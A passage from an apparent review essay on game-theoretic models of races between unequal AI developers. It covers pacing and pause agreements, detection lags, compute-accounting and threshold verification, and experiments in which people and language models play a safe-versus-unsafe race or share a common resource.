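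The terms of an agreement to pace can become inadequate as the gap grows. In the illustration above, two firms on the threshold with equal top speeds can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6. If the follower's top speed falls below 0.9 while the leader's stays at 1, the leader will prefer to race, even though the danger and the threshold's speed haven't changed. A follower that catches up would have the opposite effect.

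A leader may also lose more by pausing when its advantages reinforce each other. If it stops using new systems as well as developing them, it loses the experience that would have improved the next ones. The RAND model cannot show how the leader would weigh that loss against safety, because it assumes that both sides can deploy their systems reliably and leaves out misuse and loss of control.

### Deploying before the rival does

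A developer can also use up the margin by deploying a finished system too early. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two equal players decide when to deploy, and more time for research makes success more likely. Suppose that the system works safely with probability *p*, the prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I* and a disaster costs each player *L*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the player that deploys first expects

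*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *I*,

and the other expects −(1 − *p*)*L*. The expected loss from disaster appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever *pV* is greater than *I*.

With *p* at 0.8, *I* at 10 and *L* at 400, a player deploys once the prize is worth 12.5, although it would need a prize of 112.5 to break even. If the prize is 50, the first player to deploy expects to lose 50, but it would expect to lose 80 if it waited and its rival deployed. Doubling *L*, the loss from a disaster, raises the break-even value to 212.5 but leaves the 12.5 unchanged. A higher chance of disaster does affect the decision, because it makes the prize less certain. If *p* fell to 0.4, the player would wait until the prize was worth 25.

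Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting can preserve the peace. This is the main point of disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh. In Tan's comparison, a player that waits faces the same danger because its rival deploys instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader that waits avoids the danger for a time, and its follower may wait too. Tan's result is more convincing for the last days of a close race than for the earlier years, when rivals can still respond to each other's restraint.

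Differences in safety skill, real or perceived, can make early deployment more attractive. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rival's has only a 75 percent chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If its rival agreed with these estimates, it would wait until the prize was worth 40. But each player may believe that its own system is the safer one, and then both will hurry.

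A large and visible lead has the opposite effect. A leader that knows its rival cannot deploy for a long time has no need to hurry and can weigh the prize against the full harm of a disaster. Tan expects this calm to end as the capability to deploy comes within reach. A follower that sees its rival about to win may then release an unsafe system first, for much the same reason that the follower gambles in Stafford and colleagues' work.

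### Safety investment that developers choose

None of these models shows unequal developers choosing how much to invest in safety as the race goes on. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Stafford and colleagues let states choose how cautiously to deploy, but their knowledge grows at a fixed rate and research takes no effort. Tan's players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and Tan leaves the choice of safety investment to companion work.

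Another example suggests why this omission matters. Suppose again that the leader has a top speed of 1 and the follower 0.3, and that a safety programme could permanently raise the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.6. With a constant hazard, a leader that will race forever gains nothing from the programme, because its systems stay above the threshold either way, but a leader that paces gains a great deal, because it can safely develop faster.

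At a hazard of 0.9, the programme would make pacing worth 0.476 to the leader, compared with 0.455 for racing. The leader would therefore switch to pacing, and its value would rise by about 5 percent. The follower's value would rise by about 43 percent, from 0.233 to 0.333, because the leader would no longer be racing ahead and endangering both of them.

At a hazard of 1.1, the leader would already be pacing without the programme. Faster safety progress would then raise the leader's value by almost 10 percent, more than twice the gain to each of two equal firms that were pacing together. This supports Olson's argument that a dominant member may provide a collective good, at least once the leader has a reason to stay on the threshold. The follower would lose about 3 percent, because faster safety progress would let the leader advance faster.

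The same safety research can therefore be worth proportionally more to the follower when it persuades the leader to slow down, but reduce the follower's profits when the leader would have slowed down anyway. These figures come from treating the programme as a single decision with a known result. Over time, a leader might underfund safety, hoping its follower would pay, or a follower might keep a safety method secret until the leader agreed to slow down.

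## Add imperfect monitoring and enforcement

The restraint in the previous section depended on each developer seeing immediately when the other sped up. But developers build systems before they release them, and outsiders can't easily check whether a developer is keeping a promise to go slowly. Weak enforcement tempts every developer to cheat, but it adds to the effects of inequality only if it tempts strong and weak developers to different degrees.

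### Four weaknesses

An agreement to pace development can fail because rivals learn of a breach late or never, because the penalty is smaller than the gain from the breach, or because some developers are strong enough to ignore the penalty. A developer's size affects each of these weaknesses differently.

| Weakness | Effect of a developer's size |
|---|---|
| **Late detection** | A larger developer gains more ground in the same time |
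| **Uncertain detection** | Unclear: a large project is harder to hide, but a large developer has more compute among which to hide a small one |
| **Weak penalties** | A fixed penalty matters less to a larger developer, while a proportional one matters equally to all |
| **Penalties that some can ignore** | Grows with size |

Suppose Lab A is worth $75 billion, Lab B is worth $25 billion, and a breach would raise either lab's value by 4 percent. Lab A would gain $3 billion and Lab B $1 billion. A $10 billion fine would deter Lab B if inspectors had at least a 10 percent chance of catching it, but they would need at least a 30 percent chance to deter Lab A. A fine of 20 percent of a lab's value would deter both labs if the chance of catching a breach were at least 20 percent.

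When no authority can impose a fine, the only penalty may be that the rival starts racing too. How much this hurts depends on the rival's speed. As the previous section showed, a slow follower can do little to reduce a leader's profits, so the leader can largely ignore the threat even if detection is immediate and certain. In the long-lasting commons Ostrom studied, penalties started small, but small penalties work as warnings only if someone can impose larger ones.

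### When rivals learn of a breach late

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their pacing game. A firm deploys each system a fixed time *L* after building it. Until then, the system earns nothing, creates no danger and remains hidden from the rival. Both firms start level and develop at *g*, the speed of the safety threshold. If one firm starts racing, the other keeps pacing for *L* units of time, so the first builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival then races as well, but it has the same top speed, so it never catches up.

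With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the formula for the value of cheating, per unit of current profit, becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*uL*))/*u* + e^(−*uL*)/*v*,

where *u* = *r* + λ − *a* + *bg* and *v* = *r* + λ − *a* + *b*. As before, *r* is the discount rate, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly a firm's profit responds to its own capability and its rival's. Racing is worth 1/*u* against a rival that never finds out and 1/*v* against one that responds immediately. *B*(*L*) is a weighted average of the two, and a longer lag puts more weight on 1/*u*. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) whatever the lag, and firms can sustain it as long as *B*(*L*) is no higher.

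The next table applies the formula to several hazards, using the same values as before (*a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5). With these values, pacing is worth 0.4.

| Hazard | Racing, if the rival responds at once | Racing, if the rival never finds out | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
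| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

If one unit of time is again 12 years, the firms can tolerate a lag of about seven years at a hazard of 7.5 percent a year, but only about one year at 5 percent. The ratio between the two lags is more informative than their absolute lengths.

When the hazard is lower, an agreement to pace can tolerate less delay in detecting a cheat. Pacing is equally valuable at every hazard, because firms on the threshold face no danger, but a lower hazard makes racing more attractive both before and after the rival finds out. The race that follows detection leaves the cheat 0.055 below the value of pacing at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.015 below at 0.6, and the profits earned during the lag soon make up for that smaller loss. An agreement is therefore most fragile when the danger is only just high enough to make it worthwhile. Even when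 pacing is sustainable, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh's result assumes equal firms. An illustration that is not in their paper shows what unequal capacity might change. It uses the earlier transfer, which gives one firm three-quarters of the total compute and leaves the pair with top speeds of about 1.22 and 0.71. At a hazard of 1.3, two equal firms would keep to the agreed pace however long detection took. With the unequal speeds in the same formula, the stronger firm cheats once the detection lag exceeds about 0.13, while the weaker one would lose by racing even if its rival never found out. For each unit of time that a breach stays hidden, the stronger firm gets 0.72 ahead of the agreed pace and the weaker one only 0.21. In this illustration, late detection and unequal capacity worsen each other's effects.

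### When rivals may never find out

A lag only postpones discovery, but in the race game of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an unsafe developer may go unnoticed for the whole race. Developers compete in pairs over a fixed number of rounds. A safe developer pays 1 each round, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the pair split a market income of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. In any round, others may expose an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round. An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains.

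*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the full payoffs. The next table shows them as averages per round before any disaster, where *q* is the chance of exposure in a round. An unsafe developer's share of the prize is larger partly because it needs fewer rounds to finish.

| | Market income, less safety cost | Prize, in a race of 100 rounds | Prize, in a race of a million rounds |
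|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against safe | 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Safe, against unsafe | 0.6 + 2.4*q* | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, against safe | 2.4(1 − *q*) | 150 | 0.015 |
| Unsafe, against unsafe | 2(1 − *q*²) | 75 | 0.0075 |

A developer that is exposed loses that round's income but not the prize. In the short race, certain exposure in every round would lower an unsafe developer's payoff against a safe one only from 152.4 to 150, so the penalty is too small for better detection to deter anyone. In the long race, the same exposure would remove almost everything the developer earns.

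Han and colleagues simulate a population in which developers tend to copy those that do better. In the short race, two safe developers get 50 each from the prize, while two unsafe ones each get 75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. Both therefore do better by being safe if the chance of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But safe development spreads only if that chance exceeds 78 percent, because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development takes over even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Below 33 percent, developers do better if all are unsafe, at least as measured by their own payoffs.

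Detection matters much more in the long race. If developers are either always safe or never safe, the payoffs imply that, without detection, safe conduct spreads only when the chance of disaster is above 64 percent. With a 25 percent chance of exposure in each round, that threshold falls to about 40 percent. Once the chance of exposure reaches about 49 percent, safe conduct spreads however small the chance of disaster is. Han and colleagues also include developers that begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. These developers resist unsafe rivals better than always-safe developers do when exposure is rare, but worse when it is common.

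More surprisingly, the paper concludes that in long races regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, because safe conduct can spread even where unsafe development would earn the developers more. This conclusion treats the developers' average payoff as the welfare of society. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a disaster also hurts the other competitors, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

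Every developer in this game has the same speed and the same chance of exposure, so it can't show the effects of unequal compute. Cimpeanu and colleagues study a different inequality, in the number of rivals each developer deals with, by placing up to 1,024 simulated developers on networks. Grids in which everyone has four neighbours give almost the same results as a population in which anyone can meet anyone. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes less common under almost all conditions, in both short and long races. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours tend to be connected to each other.

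The payoffs may explain this. Suppose the chance of disaster in the short race is 60 percent. A well-connected unsafe developer gets about 60 from each safe neighbour, but this falls to 30 once the neighbour copies it. A well-connected safe developer gets almost nothing from each unsafe neighbour, but this rises to 50 once the neighbour copies it. A few well-connected safe developers can therefore sustain safety where it would otherwise die out. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a minority of developers.

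This result probably does not apply to the frontier. There are only about half a dozen leading labs, they do not imitate the best-connected one, and the best-connected lab is not necessarily the one with the most chips. The result is a better guide to how safety practices might spread among the many smaller companies that build AI products.

### When developers doubt their rivals

Monitoring can also reassure a developer that its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two equal firms that can each stop developing for good. In their model, danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier never passes a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow.

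The paper then supposes that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. In the version with a constant hazard, stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is shorter than

(λ − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*).

With *a* at 0.5, *b* at 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1, the longest tolerable average delay is 15 units of time. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 cuts this to 7, so a smaller danger again requires faster monitoring. If news takes longer on average than the tolerable delay, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. If news arrives sooner, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the limit while waiting for each other.

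So far each firm knows that its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might race whatever happens, and define trust as the probability that it is willing to stop. When trust is low, both firms race in every equilibrium until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels, they may stop immediately or race forever. At high levels, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

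Faster monitoring can make it harder for the two firms to stop together. With the numbers above and an average delay of 2, they can do so if each believes there is at least a 9 percent chance that the other is willing. This threshold is low because the example is extreme. If both firms race, they can expect to survive for about one unit of time, and joint stopping is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the average delay falls to 1.25, the threshold rises to 11 percent. With faster monitoring, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait, neither gets that proof.

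At a trust level of 10 percent, the firms could therefore stop together with the slower monitoring but not with the faster. Stopping first and letting the rival follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay drops below about 0.83, and racing forever is then no longer an equilibrium. A modest improvement in monitoring could thus undo an agreement to stop, even though a larger improvement would secure it. Because the two firms are identical, the model can't show whether a leader or a follower would be harder to trust.

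### When compute grows during a pause

All these models keep the speed of a breach constant. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that stop advancing their AI systems but keep acquiring chips. Their capability gap stays the same, but the later a country breaks the pause, the more compute it can use.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind. At first, about 81 percent of its progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Since there is less to absorb as the gap closes, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because compute doubles every six months, a secret effort that begins a year into the pause would succeed in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years would succeed in 5.7 months. The leader must discover the breach and respond within that time.

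Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and 1 if both race. A country that is certain to succeed will break out. If the other has a chance *P* of responding in time, the expected payoff from breaking out is 3.2 − 2.2*P*, which is no better than compliance once *P* reaches about 32 percent. Deterrence can therefore work even when a breakout would succeed about two times in three.

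Inspectors need to work harder to reach 32 percent in a shorter time. Monitoring that would detect a continuing breach *m* times a month on average costs each country 27*m*, and each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing. The required monitoring costs 0.86 at the start and reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when a secret effort would take 6.9 months to catch up. After two years it costs 1.80, so both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

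These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The direction of change is more general, because catch-up time shrinks during any pause in which compute keeps growing. Gan also finds that some kinds of inequality help an agreement last longer, while others shorten it.

| Rivals | Time to respond at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
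| Diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, and its own research the rest | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal capability and compute, where 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Main example, but the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Main example, but the leader would win 60 percent | 12.0 | 2.9 |

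Unequal capacity prolongs the agreement because a follower with little compute of its own takes longer to catch up, but unequal stakes in the outcome of a race shorten it. A follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from keeping the agreement, so it is more tempted to break out. A leader with far more compute would probably also win a larger share of control, so these effects would tend to offset each other.

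Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about capacity from the pacing game, where a stronger firm cheats sooner. The conclusions differ because each analysis focuses on a different developer. Gan's main example fixes the time available to respond to a leader's breach at 12 months, so only the follower becomes more dangerous as compute grows. If compute also speeds up the leader's breach and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the leader's temptation to breach becomes the greater problem and the agreement fails at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

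A penalty can also fail because nobody would want to impose it. After an alarm, the leader must either restart its programme or let the follower go ahead. With Gan's main payoffs, restarting recovers 1.2 in strategic value for 0.8 in extra cost and risk. But in Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race has an 80 percent chance of disaster. At that level, the strategic value falls to 0.4, less than the extra development cost of 0.6 alone. The leader would do better to wait, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear detection. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after about six months, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

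Great danger therefore supports restraint in the pacing game but undermines it in Gan's scenario. In the pacing game, a firm that cheats is exposed to the hazard it creates, so a high enough hazard deters cheating without any punishment. In Gan's scenario, a breakout is worth the danger as long as the other country does not respond, and the danger makes a response less likely. So it matters a good deal whether a developer that secretly gets ahead can gain a decisive advantage before a disaster happens.

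### Who gains from weak enforcement

If enforcement is weak, a leader and a follower could exploit different gaps in it. The leader might develop much more capable systems than it releases, while the follower might be too small for inspectors to watch.

The same percentage margin of error in inspections lets a leader hide more computing than a smaller rival can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which inspectors measure how much work a developer's chips have done and check that its declared projects explain nearly all of it. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of each developer's work, a leader with three million chips could hide the work of 150,000, and a rival with one million could hide the work of 50,000. Only the leader could then run a secret project that needs 100,000 chips.

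The unexplained share may be larger than 5 percent. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who accepted repeated calculations as the reason for the gap without checking could miss secret work amounting to a third of the chips' total operations.

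A small follower benefits from verification thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines agreements that verify compute only above a threshold, which is meant to be the smallest amount that makes a violation possible. Suppose inspectors ignore anyone with fewer than 200,000 chips. A follower with 100,000 could secretly use all of them, which is two-thirds of what the leader could hide, although the follower has only a thirtieth of the leader's compute. Under Gan's assumption about compute and pace, the follower's secret research would run about 80 percent as fast as the leader's. The follower is harmless if the threshold is correct, but could be dangerous if the threshold is too high or isn't lowered as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips.

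In Gan's example, even a small research programme lets the follower catch up with a halted leader in a year, because it can absorb the leader's knowledge. The follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. It would struggle to go much further, because once it is in front it has nothing left to absorb. Even if it kept advancing for a whole 36-month pause while the leader stayed halted, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower therefore gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

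A follower's secret progress can destroy mutual restraint without changing the technical margin, as in the earlier example of a broken promise, but a leader's secret advance uses up that margin as soon as its hidden systems can cause harm. Fudenberg and Koh's lag model leaves out the second danger because systems in the model are harmless until their owners deploy them.

The case against the leader relies on Fudenberg and Koh's formula, which they derived for equal firms, so the result for unequal firms is only an extension. The case against the follower relies on Gan's example, which works out the follower's catch-up time in detail but mostly assumes the leader's. The evolutionary models support neither case because they assume every developer is equally likely to be exposed. None of these models lets the chance of exposure depend on a developer's size, and until one does, the answer depends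 on the inspection system. Rough accounting favours the leader, while a high threshold favours the follower.

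## Compare the predictions with experiments

According to the models, a lead can make a developer more careful in a single race and less willing to wait in a continuing one, while a follower may gamble to catch up. Experimenters can test these predictions by setting the payoffs and watching what people do. In one recent experiment, people take part in a race between two companies. In older ones, people or software agents could use up a shared resource.

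### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The task adapts the race game of Han and colleagues. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds in expectation.

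Each round paid the same as in that earlier game without exposure. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit. A player earned 1.4 units more by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

At the end of the race, only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

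Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices that 338 people made after the first round. These people chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent.

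Domingos and Han later added the 10 percent maximum, at which people chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. This rate is significantly higher than at the other two levels in a simple comparison, but the difference is no longer clear in regressions that account for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups took part on different dates and differed in make-up. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group.

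The large prize may explain why even a maximum risk of 90 percent did not deter people. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, each earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs. The risk of that is only 10 percent, so the player's expected payoff is about 99 units. The rival can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once. At every level of risk, a player therefore does better by being slightly less safe than a Safe rival, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the smallest advantage decides the race.

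### Position and the rival's last move

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that Domingos and Han ran after their registered predictions failed. They estimated how the odds of an Unsafe choice changed with each player's previous choice and with the gap between the two companies.

When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. The coefficient is −0.296 (p = 0.048) in the regression that accounts for a player's first choice of the race and −0.238 (p = 0.113) in the one that does not. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none really existed. Only the first p-value is below the 0.05 threshold that researchers usually use, and only narrowly.

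The association also depends on what the players had just done. Summing the coefficients from the first of these regressions gives a separate estimate for each case. The last column shows how one more step of lead would change a player's chance of choosing Unsafe if that chance were otherwise 50 percent.

| Previous round | Coefficient for one more step of lead | Chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
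| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | 0.205 | 55% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead. The paper does not give the uncertainty of these sums, and the smaller ones could easily be zero. In the regressions with a single effect of position for all four cases, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the usual level. The data therefore do not support a claim as strong as "falling behind drives unsafe development".

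The rival's last move was a more consistent predictor. Its coefficient lies between 0.607 and 0.863 in the main regressions, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Even at the lowest estimate, an Unsafe move by the rival would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. This fits the models in which each developer holds back only while it expects the other to do so.

Some of that association may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival. For example, two people who both like to take risks will often choose Unsafe one after the other without either copying the other. In the registered regression, which allows for such differences, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Domingos and Han also warn that their estimates do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

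Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers on average. This gap follows from the rules, so it isn't evidence against the careful leader. Both players have the same number of rounds, and every Unsafe choice adds half a step, so the player with more Unsafe choices always wins.

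### Why the race is an indirect test

The experiment provides only limited evidence about unequal developers because all the players started level, with the same speeds, pay and potential loss. They became unequal only in position, and only through their own choices. A player one step ahead had made two more Unsafe choices than their rival. People who liked taking risks therefore tended to get ahead, which could hide any tendency for players to choose more safely once they were in front. A fair test would put some players ahead at random, or give them a faster company.

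The other difficulty is that a player's Unsafe choices put only that player's earnings at risk, so the players had no shared margin to overuse.

Private risk may also have made followers look more reckless than they would be if a disaster hit everyone. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up no longer faces that risk and still earns 1.4 units more each round from Unsafe development. But a leader puts the whole prize at greater risk with every Unsafe choice. Players therefore have a reason to be more careful when leading than when hopelessly behind, whatever they feel about losing. Given these incentives, the association with position was strikingly weak.

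The race in the experiment included no agreement that players could break. Players saw every move as soon as both had chosen, so neither could get ahead in secret. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to what they see a rival do than that inequality changes how safely they act.

### People with unequal shares of a common resource

Economists have deliberately made participants unequal in experiments on common-pool resources. In *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) asked whether talking still helps a group use a resource well when its members differ in size. The 1992 version of the paper measures size by how much each person can take, so the members differ in capacity, much like AI developers with unequal compute.

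Earlier experiments found that talking helps identical users agree on how much to take in total and on a rule for dividing it. The rule gives them all the same amount, so they have little to argue about.

Users of a shared resource have more to agree on when they differ in size. Large users would lose the most under equal quotas, as in the Texas shrimp fishery. If everyone cut their use by the same percentage instead, large users would still take more than small ones. Both rules can protect the resource equally well, but large and small users would prefer different ones.

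When people in repeated commons experiments cannot talk, cooperation usually declines from one round to the next. Talking face to face reversed that decline in several experiments, including one by Hackett and colleagues in which participants had unequal capacities. This is mildly encouraging for agreements among unequal AI developers. But the participants could explain themselves in person and were playing for small sums, while a developer would have to keep its promise through months of commercial pressure.

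It is less clear whether inequality itself makes people take more. Experiments with unequal endowments, on both common pools and public goods, have given mixed evidence about whether inequality raises cooperation, as the theory of commons would lead us to expect. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) cite a 2003 study of real wealth by Cárdenas as finding that differences among participants raise over-extraction.

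### Language models in the same race

Pham, Domingos, Han and colleagues gave the two-player race to seven language models. How often players chose Unsafe varied far more between models than it did for people across the three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

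Similar averages could come from quite different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but it hardly responded to its rival. The rival's last move carries 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, but 7 percent in one of GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high.

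At its main setting, an evolutionary model of the task predicts that 99 percent of choices will be Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People showed no such sharp drop, choosing Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at the same three risk levels.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four or five companies. Pham and colleagues sorted the models' choices by the company's position in the race, counting a company tied for first as a leader. In some races, the prompt included a persona, a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks.

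| Share of choices that were Unsafe | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking persona | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano was more careful when it was ahead than when it was behind, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. With a risk-seeking persona, it was less careful when ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because companies that choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be ahead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, and persona mattered much more than position in both models. Changing the persona from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by about 50 percentage points in GPT-5-nano and 98 in GPT-5.4-nano.

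Adding companies had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Every company in these races had the same speed, so they do not test unequal capacity.

A language model may also produce sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by asking it about the rules and particular moments in a race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it identified the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and the state after a further move 22 percent of the time. It calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time.

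Qwen's choices also depended on details that should not matter. When the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe, changing the story around the game shifted its Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points if P meant Safe, but had no effect if Q meant Safe. Pham and colleagues did not give the seven models the same test, so we do not know how well those models kept track of the race. Until researchers check this, the races are weak evidence about strategy and even weaker evidence about the people who run AI companies.

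### Software agents that share a resource

The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues does include a shared loss. Four copies of one language model draw on a common energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy plays an electricity user that generates a surplus by day and needs power at night. It can store its surplus, add some to the reserve, cut its own consumption or take power from the reserve. The reserve refills fastest when half full and not at all when empty, unless the copies add to it.

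In the prompt, each agent's goal is to keep its own supply running for as long as possible. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents cannot communicate or see what the others have taken.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand constant and varied how quickly the reserve refilled. When its maximum refill rate at least matched demand, agents based on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 kept the reserve at least half full, or very close to it. When demand exceeded that rate by 20 percent, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Almost all the resulting shortages came in the second half of a run, and they affected the same agents that had caused them.

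The language model agents could have avoided this by using less of the reserve early on. In a separate calculation, even purely selfish users preserved the reserve if their discount factor was 0.95 per round. At 0.90, they depleted it about as badly as the agents did. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, although poor planning or a failure to understand the reserve would produce the same behavior. Extra reasoning effort helped the Gemini agents a great deal but didn't help the other two groups.

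All four agents in each run were identical, but this equality did not protect the reserve. This agrees with Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's two-fisher model, in which equal users may limit their fishing or rush to fish. The experiment cannot show whether unequal agents would have done better or worse.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, did give one agent an advantage. Their agents were much simpler programs that learned by trial and error to collect apples on a map. Apples grew back faster where more remained, and not at all where none did. Some agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

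In one experiment, only one of the 12 agents had the beam. It learned to drive the others out of a small territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than its rivals. The other 11 generally stripped the rest of the map. The inequality protected part of the resource by turning it into private property, whose owner would bear the full loss of any future harvest it destroyed.

A leading AI developer cannot reserve part of the safety margin for itself in this way, because a large enough disaster would affect it too. Blocking its rivals' access to chips could give it a power like the beam. More compute of its own would only let it collect faster.

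When every agent had the beam, the agents first depleted the apples so badly that they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. The harvest recovered once they learned to use the beam on one another, because fewer of them were collecting at any moment. Perolat and colleagues estimate that the average harvest would be highest if seven agents did not use the beam and the rest did. But that arrangement is not an equilibrium, because each of the seven would gain by using it too.

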